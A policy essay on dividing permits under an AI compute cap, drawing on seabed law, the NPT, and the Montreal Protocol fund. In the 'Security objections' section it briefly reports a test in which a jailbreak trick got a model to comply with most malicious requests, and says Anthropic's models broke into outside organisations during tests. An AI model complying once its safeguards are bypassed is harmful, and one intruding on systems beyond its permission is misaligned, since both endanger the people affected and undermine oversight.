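Negotiators dividing compute permits would probably look at how states have divided other valuable things. International law offers two opposite doctrines. Under the common heritage of mankind, no state may own a resource, and everyone shares the benefits. Under permanent sovereignty, each state controls the natural resources in its own territory. Metal ore on the mid-Pacific seabed is common heritage, while a copper mine in Chile belongs to Chile. States can give something either status by treaty, whether or not it is a commons in the moral sense.

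### Malta and the ocean floor

On 1 November 1967 Arvid Pardo, Malta's ambassador to the United Nations, warned a committee of the General Assembly that rich countries were about to divide up the ocean floor. Potato-shaped nodules of manganese, copper, nickel and cobalt lie there, several kilometres below the surface. According to the UN General Assembly's *First Committee, 1515th Meeting* (1967), Pardo cited an estimate that the Pacific nodules held enough cobalt for 200,000 years at the 1960 rate of use, compared with 40 years for known reserves on land.

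Under a 1958 treaty, a coastal state had rights over the adjacent seabed to whatever depth it could exploit. Pardo thought this would let advanced countries claim more as their machines improved. He called it an illusion that poor coastal states would gain if countries divided the whole seabed between them, because a country with the right equipment would not leave a rich deposit alone when the state with theoretical jurisdiction over it could not mine it. He quoted an American congressman who asked "why the rush?" and feared that new legal barriers would deter investment. Pardo replied that once states had taken the seabed, nobody could reverse it.

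Arvid Pardo proposed declaring the seabed beyond national limits a common heritage of mankind. Odunton (2012), in *The United Nations Law of the Sea Convention at Thirty*, recalls that Pardo wanted a special agency to run it and to put poor countries first when sharing any profits. In her introduction to Pardo's *The Common Heritage* (1975), a collection of his speeches, Elisabeth Mann Borgese says he feared a race for the seabed like the colonial division of Africa. A proposal to give compute the same status today would come at a much later stage than Pardo's did, since companies already own most of the machines.

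### What the Convention shares

Part XI of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, adopted in 1982, covers the seabed beyond national jurisdiction, and the United Nations' *Principles Governing the Area* sets out its main articles. No state, company or person may own any part of this seabed. Rights to its minerals belong to mankind as a whole, and an International Seabed Authority acts on mankind's behalf. Mining must benefit everyone, with particular regard to developing countries, and the Authority must promote the transfer of mining technology to them.

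These rules leave room for private companies. Nobody may own the ore on the seabed, but a contractor may sell nodules it has raised under the Authority's rules. The Convention also calls for "equitable sharing" of the benefits, which need not mean equal shares. A compute treaty on this model could declare the permitted total a common heritage and let an international body issue temporary permits. Amazon would still own its chips and sell their output, but its permits would expire. The treaty could still allocate permits by past holdings, population or auction.

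The Convention also requires a company applying to mine to propose an area large enough for two mines and divide it into two parts of equal estimated value. The Authority keeps one part for developing countries or for its own mining company, the Enterprise, and the applicant gets the other. The applicant has a reason to divide the area fairly because it doesn't know which part it will lose.

A treaty could copy the division into halves, though nobody would need to choose between the halves because permits are identical. In the worked example, if Blocs A and B gave Bloc C half of the permits they receive under grandfathering, they would keep 30 and 6, and Bloc C would have 44. That is less than the 63.2 it would get by population, but more than five times what it would get by holdings.

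### Places for pioneer investors

A few countries and companies had already spent heavily on searching for nodules. The conference that wrote the Convention protected them in a separate text, Resolution II. UN Digital Library's *Pioneer Investors* defines them as states and enterprises that had spent at least $30 million on seabed nodules before January 1983. Each could register for an exclusive right to explore up to 150,000 square kilometres, an area larger than Greece. When mining began, they would have priority over every other applicant except the Enterprise. In return, they had to find a second area of equal value for the Authority, pay fees and gradually give up half of their own area.

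Kotlinski records that India registered as the first pioneer investor in August 1987, and that France, Japan and the Soviet Union followed in December. China became the fifth in 1991. According to *Preparatory Commission welcomes China as fifth pioneer investor*, the earlier four could count on receiving contracts once the Convention came into force. A committee paper from the United Nations negotiations says the conference had to deal with the countries that held the technology because the Authority could not control its distribution, unfair as it was. In the paper's words, "pragmatism has prevailed over idealism".

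Even the best-known common heritage regime, the one for the seabed, protected early investors. Chip owners could fairly cite it, but it gives them less than they might want because the protection didn't grow with the investment. An investor who had spent $300 million could register no more seabed than one who had spent $30 million (about $100 million today, enough to buy roughly 3,000 H100 chips at 2025 prices). A similar rule for compute would treat Microsoft and a medium-sized cloud company alike, whereas grandfathering would give Microsoft far more.

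Pioneers also received priority over later applicants, but not the profits created by a legal limit, and the Authority could still charge them for mining. The closest equivalent for compute might be a guarantee that existing owners could buy permits before newcomers, at full price.

The cut-off date was generous. The conference adopted the Convention in April 1982, which gave anyone who had already spent close to $30 million eight months to spend the rest. Developing countries had two more years. A compute treaty could also give poorer countries more time to qualify, although that would reward them for buying chips just when the cap was meant to limit computing power.

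### How industrial countries changed the bargain

These concessions did not satisfy the United States, which voted against the Convention. In 1990 the UN Secretary-General, Javier Pérez de Cuéllar, opened talks to persuade the industrial countries to join. He noted that commercial mining was no longer expected before the next century and that governments had come to favour markets more (United Nations, 2025). The talks covered nine disputed matters, including technology transfer, production limits, the cost to governments and voting. Negotiators were still discussing the treatment of pioneer investors at the last meeting, in 1994.

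The agreement that followed kept the words "common heritage" but removed many of the rules that would have put them into practice. It ended compulsory transfer of technology and released governments from paying for the Enterprise's first mine. It also dropped limits on seabed production, which were meant to protect countries that mined the same metals on land. The Authority's Council now includes four members chosen from the countries that have invested most in seabed mining, and any three of them can block an important decision. Pioneer investors also escaped some of their original duties by accepting new ones (United Nations, 1994).

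The United States, whose objections did most to change the deal, still has not joined, even though other countries gave up much of what they had won to bring it in. If Bloc C accepts a smaller quota to persuade Bloc A to sign a compute treaty, it should make the concession take effect only when Bloc A ratifies.

### Seabed mining in 2026

The Authority has 172 members but has not finished its rules for commercial mining. When its Council met in March, governments still had not agreed on how to share the benefits or who would pay for damage, according to A&O Shearman's *Deep Sea Mining In 2026* (2026). Its secretary-general, Leticia Carvalho, wanted to finish the rules by the end of the year. A campaigner quoted in Grist's *Indigenous rights, the environment, and international law* counted more than 30 remaining disagreements. The Council met again in July and delayed the rules again, judging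 by the title of Eco-Business' *UN regulator delays deep-sea mining rules, extends disputed exploration deal*. By August, more than 45 countries supported a moratorium, according to blue News' *Deep-sea mining* (2026).

The United States regulates seabed mining under its own law, which Congress passed while the Convention was still under negotiation. Since January 2026, companies have been able to apply under that law for exploration and mining rights together, according to Mondaq's *NOAA Finalizes Changes To Deep Seabed Mining Regulations*. Mathlouthi (2026) reports in *The plume carries no flag* that by October the United States had begun to license commercial mining in the Pacific. The International Seabed Authority (2025) argues that the United States itself recognises the Convention as reflecting customary law, which binds states even if they have not signed a treaty.

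The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, has tried to use both systems. Its subsidiaries hold exploration contracts from the Authority, sponsored by Nauru and Tonga, while the parent company seeks permission to mine under American law. The Authority opened an inquiry, and the subsidiaries took the Authority to court. EJIL: Talk!'s *Institutional Discretion, Due Process and the Common Heritage of Humankind* (2026) describes this as the first contentious case before the Seabed Disputes Chamber. Greenpeace International (2026), which campaigns against seabed mining, complains that the company also gained access to areas reserved for developing countries.

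The same thing could happen to permits that a compute treaty reserved for Bloc C. Suppose a company from Bloc A opened a subsidiary in Bloc C and paid the local government 0.5 a year for each of the 36 permits that Blocs A and B had given up. Bloc C would earn 18 from permits worth 72, and the company would keep the other 54. Selling the reserved permits in an open auction would prevent most of this loss.

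Mathlouthi separates the seabed rules about ownership and sharing from the rules about pollution. He argues that a state outside the seabed regime, such as the United States, must still prevent harm, take proper care and assess the environmental effects before it mines, because these duties are customary law. If a similar duty applied to dangerous AI, even a state that had rejected its compute quota would have to avoid endangering others. But customary law usually grows out of what states do over time, and states have had little practice with AI.

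### The Moon

The Moon Agreement of 1979 made the Moon and its natural resources the common heritage of mankind. Its parties promised to set up an international regime when mining was about to become feasible, and to share the benefits equitably, with special consideration for both developing countries and countries that had contributed to exploring the Moon. Early investors therefore also had a recognised claim under this agreement, though nobody worked out how large it was.

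Fewer than twenty states are parties to the Moon Agreement, and the United States, Russia and China are not among them. A 2015 American law lets citizens own resources they extract in space. Leaving the details for later made the agreement easier to write, but it did not persuade the countries most likely to mine the Moon to join. If AI companies expected a compute treaty to settle the shares later, they could spend the years in between building up computing power and lobbying to keep it.

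### Oil, copper and Resolution 1803

Permanent sovereignty began as a claim by poorer countries, against foreign companies, to control their own natural resources. In the early twentieth century, many governments, often under colonial rule or pressure, had signed long concessions that let foreign firms extract oil or metal for modest payments. The Anglo-Iranian Oil Company paid more in tax to Britain than in royalties to Iran. Iran nationalised the company's oil in 1951, and Bolivia took over its largest tin mines the next year. Chile and other Latin American countries pressed the United Nations to recognise this right, and newly independent states in Asia and Africa joined them.

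In December 1962 the UN General Assembly adopted Resolution 1803 by 87 votes to 2, with France and South Africa against. The resolution recognises the right of "peoples and nations" to control their natural wealth and resources, and requires them to use this right for national development and the well-being of their people. A state may nationalise a foreign company's property for a public purpose, but it must pay "appropriate compensation". States must also honour investment agreements they have freely made. The United States voted for the resolution partly because of these protections for investors.

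Permanent sovereignty would favour rich countries if it were applied to chips. If each country controlled the compute on its territory, the United States would control most of it. Kenya could use the doctrine to stop a foreign company from taking its minerals on bad terms, but not to obtain chips in Virginia. Governments that fought for permanent sovereignty might therefore oppose extending it to compute, and some that resisted it might now support it.

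Whether a country prefers common heritage or national sovereignty often depends on whether it supplies or buys the resource. Plant breeding led some countries to change sides. In 1983 members of the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization described plant genetic resources as a heritage of mankind that everyone should be free to use. Poor countries had supplied many of the seeds, and they objected when companies sold them improved varieties protected by intellectual property. They then pressed for national control, which the Convention on Biological Diversity recognised in 1992.

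Resolution 1803 also doesn't clearly cover chips, because it concerns natural resources and chips are manufactured goods. A datacentre's land and electricity come closer. In 1974 the General Assembly adopted the Charter of Economic Rights and Duties of States, which extended permanent sovereignty to all of a state's wealth and economic activities. That would easily include datacentres, but the United States and Britain voted against the Charter, so an American diplomat who cited it today would be relying on a text the United States had rejected.

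A country that hosted a foreign datacentre might try to use the doctrine as Iran did. If five of the 75 units that Bloc A's companies own stood in Bloc C, Bloc C's government could take them and pay compensation. But oil stays in the ground after a company leaves, while chips soon become obsolete and their suppliers may refuse to replace them. Some proposed chips would also stop working without regular approval from outside the country. Bloc C would probably gain more by bargaining for taxes, jobs and reserved computing time before the company builds than by taking the machines later.

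State control of a resource is also different from control by the people who live near it. The Legal 500's *Analyzing The Legal Landscape Since Trump’s 2025 Deep Sea Mining Executive Order* (2026) describes a US government plan to lease seabed off American Samoa, although the territory's governor opposed mining there as premature. Residents near a datacentre that takes much of their electricity could be in a similar position, even if permanent sovereignty gave their government a strong claim against other countries.

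### The nuclear bargain

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 offers another way to deal with unequal holdings. It recognised as nuclear powers the five countries that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. The other parties promised never to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept inspections. In exchange, they kept the right to peaceful nuclear energy, with help from countries that had the technology, and the five promised to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

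The Non-Proliferation Treaty's cutoff date for qualifying as a nuclear-weapon state had already passed when the treaty opened for signature, so no country could rush to qualify, as investors could under Resolution II. The treaty also did much of what it was meant to do. In 1963 President Kennedy feared there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by 1975, and today there are nine. But the five recognized nuclear-weapon states gave no date for disarming, and more than fifty years later all of them still have nuclear weapons. India never joined and objected to a permanent division between countries that may have the bomb and those that may not.

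The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would create a similar division for AI, between companies that keep the very large models they have already trained and everyone else. To match the nuclear bargain, the owners would have to give other countries access to the models' benefits and promise to retire the models or put them under joint control. A country that accepted this would be wise to ask for a deadline. With the five-year timetable for moving from shares based on holdings to shares based on population, for example, other countries could check every year whether Bloc A had kept its promise.

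The Non-Proliferation Treaty is a much weaker analogy for an aggregate cap than for a run threshold, because it does not ration reactors or uranium. A country without the bomb may enrich as much uranium as it likes for peaceful purposes, provided it accepts inspection. The treaty therefore offers no rule for dividing 80 permits among countries that all want them for peaceful uses.

### Chips for countries that regulate AI

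*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) applies the nuclear model to chip exports. Article III of the Non-Proliferation Treaty bars countries from exporting nuclear material or processing equipment to states that do not accept safeguards from the International Atomic Energy Agency. Belfield proposes a similar agency for AI, which would write safety standards, monitor large AI projects and help countries share the benefits. Members of his "Secure Chips Agreement" would refuse to sell large quantities of the best chips to any country whose regulation did not meet the standards. A country that later met them could buy again.

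He thinks exporters could enforce this because there are so few of them. Many steps in making AI chips involve only one to three companies, whereas each kind of nuclear equipment under comparable controls has between six and 59 manufacturers. A registry of chips could begin with reports from six companies, including Nvidia and TSMC. A country could not avoid enforcement for long by stockpiling chips, because they would soon become outdated.

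Belfield's rule determines who may buy chips, but not how many each buyer gets. If every country in Bloc C met the standards, the bloc would still have only the chips it could afford, perhaps the 10 units it has now. The rule would fit an aggregate cap better as a condition for receiving permits, but the treaty parties would need another way to divide the permits among the countries that qualified.

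He expects critics to call the agreement unfair for the same reason they criticise the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and suggests that the United Arab Emirates or Saudi Arabia might resent it. He replies that export controls already cut off China's access to advanced chips, while his agreement would at least give it a way to regain access. This gives China a reason to prefer his plan to the controls, but it does not make the plan fair, because the countries that set the terms would also be the ones that sell the chips. A condition about safety standards is much easier to defend if every country has a say in writing them.

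Belfield also thinks the agency would probably begin with American allies and without China. That might be enough for an export rule, but a global cap without China would limit much less. His agency could also take a long time to become effective. The nuclear agency began work in 1957, but its members did not agree on the model for its inspections until the early 1970s.

### Permits, unbuilt chips and trained models

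The doctrines fit some things much better than others:

| | Common heritage | Permanent sovereignty |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Poor fit, since companies made them and own them | Partial fit, since Resolution 1803 covers only natural resources |
| Datacentres | Only if states built them together | Good fit for the land and electricity |
| Permits | Good fit if the treaty creates them for everyone | Lets a state license its own companies, but doesn't set its quota |
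| Trained models | Possible, because people can copy them | Weak fit, because copies can leave the country |

Common heritage would be easiest to apply to compute that nobody has built. If a cap allowed as much growth as Plan A, the parties could leave existing chips alone and declare all permits for new ones a common heritage. Builders could then lease the permits for a few years at a time, as miners would lease seabed. This would protect early investors while taking very little from everyone else, since existing chips are a tiny fraction of what the plan would allow. If a cap instead allows only 80 of 100 existing units to run, there is no unbuilt compute to set aside, so any share for Bloc C has to come from permits that present owners could use themselves.

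Proposals to share AI more widely have mostly avoided such a fight over ownership. Belfield reports that France's national AI commission wanted a "1% AI" solidarity mechanism to pay for computing infrastructure in developing countries. China's leaders have called for AI to become an international public good. Both ideas share the Convention's concern for developing countries, but neither would stop a company or a state from owning AI systems. States can also use the language of common heritage without giving it much force. In 1997 UNESCO's members declared the human genome the heritage of humanity, but only "in a symbolic sense".

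Trained models would be easier to share than chips, but anyone who receives a copy may be able to remove its safeguards. Pardo described a similar problem with other technologies in 1969, when he told the United Nations that the same techniques often serve peaceful and military purposes, which sometimes can be told apart only by how the final product is used.

A 2001 seed treaty is a possible model for a compromise. Its parties keep sovereignty over their plants but pool samples of 64 crops for breeders everywhere. A company that develops a new variety from a sample must pay part of its sales into a common fund if it stops others from using the variety for research and breeding. A compute treaty could require a similar payment from AI companies that train models under its permits and keep them closed. The seed treaty does not require this payment from companies that leave their varieties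 open, but a compute treaty should probably not lower the payment for a company that publishes a dangerous model.

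## Whether a safety treaty should be concerned with fair shares

The seabed convention was meant to share the wealth of the ocean floor, so its drafters had to ask who should get what. A compute treaty would be meant to prevent a catastrophe. Some people therefore want to set the limit, persuade the states with the chips to sign, and leave global justice to other institutions. Their critics think a treaty on unfair terms would be wrong and probably also weak.

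### The case for a treaty about safety alone

In *Climate Change Justice* (2010), the law professors Eric Posner and David Weisbach accept that rich countries should do more for poor ones, but they oppose using a climate treaty for this. They argue that states join treaties that serve their interests, so a treaty can succeed only if every state believes the treaty will make it better off. They call this condition International Paretianism, after the economist Vilfredo Pareto.

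Suppose Bloc A in the worked example values the cap's protection at 50 a year. It won't sign a treaty that allocates permits by population, which would cost it about 114 a year, but it might sign one that costs it 40. If it valued the protection at 200, it would gain even under the population rule. The more seriously Bloc A takes the danger, the larger the cost it could accept and still benefit, so a government that calls a cap essential to human survival can't easily claim that 114 a year is too much to pay for it.

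The risk of delay is a stronger reason to keep the treaty simple. If negotiators spent a year arguing about shares while the world's stock of chips grew 2.5- to 3.3-fold, the 100 units would become 250 to 330. A cap of 80 would then leave 170 to 250 units idle instead of 20. At 0.6 a year for each idle unit, the owners' annual loss would rise from 12 to between 102 and 150, and their opposition would grow with it. Scher and colleagues add that a treaty becomes harder to verify the longer states wait, because chips spread and more companies learn to make them.

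Posner and Sunstein argue that direct aid reaches poor people better than permits do, which also favours a treaty about safety alone. But their argument depends on the aid arriving. The United States closed its aid agency, USAID, in 2025 and moved the remaining programmes to the State Department. If a treaty gives Bloc C less computing power because aid is the better tool, and no aid follows, Bloc C gets nothing to make up for it.

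A treaty that only limits the size of each training run doesn't have to divide up computing power, but one that caps the total has to allocate permits. If its drafters decline to discuss fairness, they will probably end up with the division that the states with the chips prefer, which is still a decision about distribution.

### Security objections

Some opponents of equal shares worry less about whether states would sign than about who would end up with the computing power. *2028* (2026), a policy paper from the AI company Anthropic, argues that democracies must keep a large lead over the Chinese Communist Party. The party already uses AI to censor speech and watch ethnic minorities. Dictators have always needed many people to carry out repression, and the paper warns that powerful AI could remove that need. It calls for tighter US export controls, which it says could put American developers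 12 to 24 months ahead by 2028.

The paper also argues that if the two countries were level, companies on both sides would feel pressure to release models without careful testing, and governments would hesitate to regulate them. It cites an American government test in which DeepSeek's R1-0528 model complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to bypass its safeguards, compared with 8 per cent for American models. Anthropic sells models that compete with DeepSeek's, so it has a commercial interest in these controls. Its models also broke into three outside organisations during tests, so a lead for American companies doesn't guarantee careful conduct.

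Anthropic raised its worry when writing about export controls, but it also applies to permits. Under grandfathering, Bloc A has five permits for every one of Bloc B's. Under the population rule, Bloc B has more than four for every one of Bloc A's. But Bloc B gains only 1.6 permits, because nearly all the permits Bloc A loses go to Bloc C, which contains India, Brazil and most of the world's other democracies, as well as many dictatorships. Bloc A could buy most of its permits back, but its lead would depend on Bloc C being willing to sell to it and not to Bloc B.

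This is a good reason for Bloc A to refuse to give up permits or chips, but a much weaker reason to refuse to share the money, since paying Kenyans does not let China run more chips while the cap holds.

Anthropic also thinks that safety talks with China are most likely to succeed when the United States is far ahead. A member of the AI Futures Project, replying to a critic of Plan A in July 2026, wrote that the party falling behind usually has more reason to want a deal than the party in the lead. If both are right, a large American lead would make China want a treaty more and the United States want one less, but a cap requires both to sign. The critic doubts that China sees itself as losing. He puts the American lead in AI models at perhaps eight months, and notes that China is ahead in batteries, electricity generation and industrial robots.

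Someone can want democracies to lead in AI and also want AI progress to slow down. In September, four months after Anthropic's paper, the company's chief executive wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" (Amodei, 2026). He also warned against leaving the technology to authoritarian powers. Someone with both concerns could support a cap and still want most of the permitted chips to stay in democracies.

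Sharing compute could also increase the danger. Dennis and colleagues warn that some kinds of sharing could intensify competition between developers, which tends to make them less careful. More datacentres in more countries would also mean more places to inspect, though inspection need not cost much. In the 80,000 Hours interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Daniel Kokotajlo gives his group's estimate that about 99 per cent of the compute that matters for AI is in large datacentres that governments could declare. Monitoring equipment would add perhaps 0.1 to 1 per cent to the cost of each new one. The bigger risk is that a host government might expel the inspectors.

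### Fair terms and the states that must comply

The United States and China could start a cap without anyone else, but they couldn't keep it going alone for long. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only those two stopped, the next closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. By then the treaty would need governments that hold few chips to report large datacentres, stop smugglers and let inspectors in.

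A government that resents a treaty can carry it out slowly and badly. Experiments with the ultimatum game suggest how strongly people react to unfair offers. One player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. When the proposer offers less than about a fifth, the other player refuses roughly half the time, even though this means giving up money. Governments have more at stake and more time to think, so they may accept worse terms than these players. But they also answer to voters, who may react much like the players.

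Fairness may also affect whether states have a duty to obey the treaty. John Rawls held that people who accept the benefits of a cooperative scheme have a duty to follow its rules, but only if the scheme is just. On this view, if grandfathering is unjust, Bloc C's governments may have a weaker duty to comply than Bloc A's.

Part of the duty would remain even if the rule were unfair. Just as low pay doesn't excuse a lorry driver for driving drunk, a small quota for Kenya wouldn't excuse a Kenyan company for training a dangerous model. But Kenya would have less of a duty to pay for searches for hidden chips. It would also have less of a duty to keep safe computing switched off so that the total stays at 80, since Bloc A could switch off some of its own instead.

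Fair shares also matter more the longer a cap lasts, and Scher and colleagues think theirs might last for decades. Suppose an aggregate cap lasted 20 years with grandfathered permits, and each bloc invested its scarcity rent at 5 per cent. Bloc A would end up with about 3,970 and Bloc C, which has nearly 20 times as many people, with about 530. After 20 years, an unequal division that seems tolerable as an emergency measure would have shaped a generation's wealth.

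Caney's view is that justice concerns everything a person has, and not each good separately. On that view, nobody can call the permit rule acceptable without checking what else Bloc C receives. The treaty's drafters would therefore have to think more about global justice, so the view does not help those who want to leave shares out.

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner attacks Posner and Weisbach's test because it compares each state's position under the treaty with its position without one, so the countries with the most to lose without a treaty can be charged the most. Posner and Weisbach acknowledge that a climate treaty might involve payments to the United States and China, possibly even from very poor and vulnerable countries such as Bangladesh. Gardiner regards this as extortion. If the cap were worth 100 a year to Bloc C, the test would let Bloc A keep nearly all the permits and also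 charge Bloc C up to 100 a year. Posner and Weisbach can answer that they are describing what states will sign, and that Bloc C would still be no worse off than without a cap.

In *A Perfect Moral Storm* (2011), Gardiner warns that people who can pass the burdens of a problem to others are tempted by convenient arguments, and "it isn't feasible" can be one of them. Like Cohen's kidnapper, Bloc A can't use this argument as an excuse if its own refusal is the obstacle. But an official from Malawi deciding whether to sign can use it, because she doesn't control Bloc A's choice.

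### The ozone fund

The best evidence that fairer terms can bring states into a treaty comes from the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limited chemicals that damage the ozone layer. It gave developing countries that used little of these chemicals ten extra years to comply. China and India, which had more than a third of the world's people, still stayed out because they objected to paying for a problem that rich countries had mostly caused and wanted help to buy the substitutes.

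In 1990 the parties to the Montreal Protocol agreed to set up the Multilateral Fund, which pays developing countries' extra costs of complying, such as converting a refrigerator factory. The first three-year budget was $160 million, with up to $80 million more if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. The fund has since spent more than $4 billion, and its donors agreed on $965 million for 2024 to 2026. Every member of the United Nations now belongs to the protocol, and the parties have stopped using nearly 99 per cent of the chemicals it controls.

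The fund's committee has seven members from developing countries and seven from the others. If they can't reach consensus, a decision needs two-thirds of the votes, including a majority within each group. This prevents donors from imposing their terms and recipients from voting themselves more money without the other group's support.

The protocol also succeeded for reasons other than the fund. It restricted trade with countries that stayed outside it. Chemical companies had substitutes, whereas a developer who needs a very large training run has no safe equivalent. American officials had estimated that the protocol's benefits to the United States were many times the cost. The money also didn't guarantee compliance. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, a banned gas, were rising. Others later traced much of the rise to eastern China, even though China had received money from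 the fund to stop producing the gas. Emissions fell again after the discovery.

The fund is also small by comparison, with a current budget of about $320 million a year, or roughly a twentieth of 1 per cent of what America's largest technology companies are spending on AI clusters in 2026. Rich governments' willingness to pay that much is weak evidence that they would give up most of the scarcity rent on compute.

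The principle behind the fund is closer to Posner and Weisbach's than to equal shares. It covers the cost of joining, so that a country loses nothing by signing, but it doesn't give everyone an equal right to the chemicals. If Bloc C's customers in the worked example buy the output of 20 units, the cap costs them 20 a year by raising the price from 2 to 3, and Bloc C's owners lose 1.2 on their two idle chips. A fund like Montreal's would pay Bloc C about 21 a year. That is more than the 16 in scarcity rent it earns under grandfathering, but only a sixth of the 126 it would earn under the population rule. The ozone treaty is therefore good evidence for compensating poor countries, but it only weakly suggests that they would hold out for equal shares.

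### Who decides under the proposed treaties

Scher and colleagues would give control of their agreement to an Executive Council with two initial members, the United States and China. They say this reflects the balance of power, and that the parties can change the agreement more quickly if few of them have to approve. The council could later admit other powerful states or those with particular influence over AI development. The Netherlands could argue for a seat because it makes lithography machines, but Malawi has nothing comparable to offer.

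Other countries could expect security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. If that didn't persuade them, the members could impose sanctions and visa bans, and disrupt forbidden projects if necessary. The council could also change the training thresholds, so two governments could decide how much risk everyone else lives with. A small council makes sense for responding quickly to a new danger, but it is much harder to justify for relaxing a limit.

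Plan A has no council of this kind. It begins with the United States and China and would eventually include every country with a major AI programme or an important part of the chip supply chain. Each government regulates its own companies, but research on new models is done openly so that companies in other countries can learn from it and catch up. Countries can share knowledge this way without having to agree on quotas for it. A Kenyan laboratory could read how an American company trained its model, but it would still need the chips to do the same.

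The July critic of Plan A objects that it covers verification at length but barely explains how governments would settle disagreements. In the scenario, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on AI that keeps learning while people use it. American regulators think this is dangerous and Chinese regulators don't, and the two presidents threaten each other until they agree on a ban. In general, countries forbid a practice when a majority of them, "weighted by bargaining clout", consider it unsafe. The critic argues that the point of an agreement is to replace such contests with rules, as the World Trade Organization's procedure for trade disputes was meant to do. He also thinks the gap will be hard to fill, because the United States and China would both resist giving other countries the deciding vote.

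A member of the AI Futures Project replied that the group had debated how much structure to include, and still thought that openness and mutual threats to destroy compute would improve on the present situation. He invited the critic to propose something better. That is a fair answer to someone comparing Plan A with an uncontrolled race, but it doesn't help a poor country that wants to know what it would gain by signing, since such a country has almost no bargaining power.

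Plan A might even impose burdens on such countries that outweigh the votes it gives them. If the deal collapsed, each side would want to destroy the other's new chips without starting a war, so the plan suggests building datacentres in third countries. The United States might build in Mongolia, and China in Canada. Mongolia would get jobs and tax revenue, but it would also host machines that China was entitled to destroy. It could reasonably demand a large payment and a say in when China could destroy them.

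Another commenter on the July post thinks the powerful would drop any such protections for outsiders. He argues that governments and companies able to carry out a plan with the protections could also carry it out without them, and would have every reason to. This may be too pessimistic, since the United States and China would still need other countries to help with enforcement. But his argument is a reason for outsiders to insist on votes and payments in the treaty text instead of relying on goodwill afterwards.

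### The talks between the United States and China

By December 2026 the United States and China were discussing AI safety, but neither had publicly proposed limiting the world's compute. According to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026), the two countries held their first AI dialogue in September, while the Chinese government was courting other countries with open-source AI. Presidents Trump and Xi agreed later that month to hold what the White House calls a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026).

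The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described the agenda on 10 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the United States and China to compare how they test advanced models before release. They had also agreed to set up a direct channel for warning each other about serious incidents.

The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. In its account of the meeting, China promised more cooperation on AI, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Bessent said afterwards that both leaders wanted humans to take part in any military decision that involves AI, though TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would check this. Back in Washington, Trump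 announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI, though he had long resisted regulation. He gave no details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). The two were due to meet for the fourth time that year at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

Incident channels and shared testing methods don't require the two governments to divide anything, which may be why they could agree on them. Meanwhile, the United States is deciding by itself who gets chips. On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, an American rule further restricting China's access to advanced AI chips took effect, according to *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026). Trump also said he would not let American companies build datacentres abroad. Enforcing this would rule out Plan A's datacentres in Mongolia and make it harder for poorer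 countries to host American compute.

The dialogue could still help prepare for a cap. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, recommends using the dialogue to write joint guidelines for rapid gains in AI ability and to prepare ways of verifying compliance. Any cap would need that verification, however the parties later decided to share the computing power.

Other countries have had little part in these talks. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants the G20 to agree on a "Manchester Compact" in November 2027. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* (2026) lists his four safeguards as human control, openness about risks, independent assessment and public benefit, including in science and medicine. Only public benefit concerns distribution, and it doesn't specify which countries' people should benefit. Enikos.gr's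 *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, a Greek account of reporting by Politico, says the plan would need American and Chinese approval, and quotes a person close to the discussions who thinks success would be a huge victory for middle powers. The G20 includes India, Brazil, South Africa and the African Union, so Bloc C would have more of a voice there than in Shenzhen, but most of the world's poorest countries have no seat of their own.

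### Keeping the chips in place and sharing the rest

A compromise would leave chips in datacentres that inspectors can already monitor, but share the money, the use of AI and the votes among countries. This would answer most of the security objection, because nobody would have to send chips or trained models to a rival. It would also give poorer countries a reason to help with enforcement.

In the worked example, an auction would leave 138 a year after compensation for idle chips and the cost of inspections. The parties could divide it in several ways:

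| Rule for dividing the 138 | Bloc A | Bloc B | Bloc C |
|---|---|---|---|
| By chip holdings | 103.5 | 20.7 | 13.8 |
| Half by holdings, half by population | 54.5 | 22.1 | 61.4 |
| By population | 5.5 | 23.5 | 109 |

Bloc B receives nearly the same under all three rules, so American voters who dislike paying China would have little to object to, and the main dispute would be between Bloc A and Bloc C. Splitting the difference would give Bloc C almost three times what a fund on the Montreal model would pay. Bloc A would receive 49 a year less than under division by holdings, so by Posner and Weisbach's test it should sign if it thinks the cap's protection is worth more than that.

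The cap could begin before the parties settle this argument. They could pay the 138 into a shared account from the first year and divide it later. Bloc A might then drag out the talks, since it would rather leave the money in the account than see most of it go to Bloc C. The treaty could discourage this by naming a rule, such as the division by halves, that applies if the parties haven't agreed after three years.

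The payments could also support safety directly if countries had to follow safety rules to receive them, much as Dennis and colleagues suggest for access to AI's benefits. The threat of losing the money would be serious only if a country's share was large enough to matter. Under the division by holdings, all of Bloc C's countries together would have 13.8 a year to lose.

Access could be provided as reserved computing time. For example, the output of eight of the 80 units could be reserved for public services in Bloc C. People who use a model over the internet can't strip out its safeguards, as they could with their own copy, and the provider can cut off someone who tries to build a weapon. But the provider could also cut off a whole country during a trade dispute. Spreading the reserved time over datacentres in several countries would reduce that danger, as would requiring a treaty body's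 approval before a host could suspend access.

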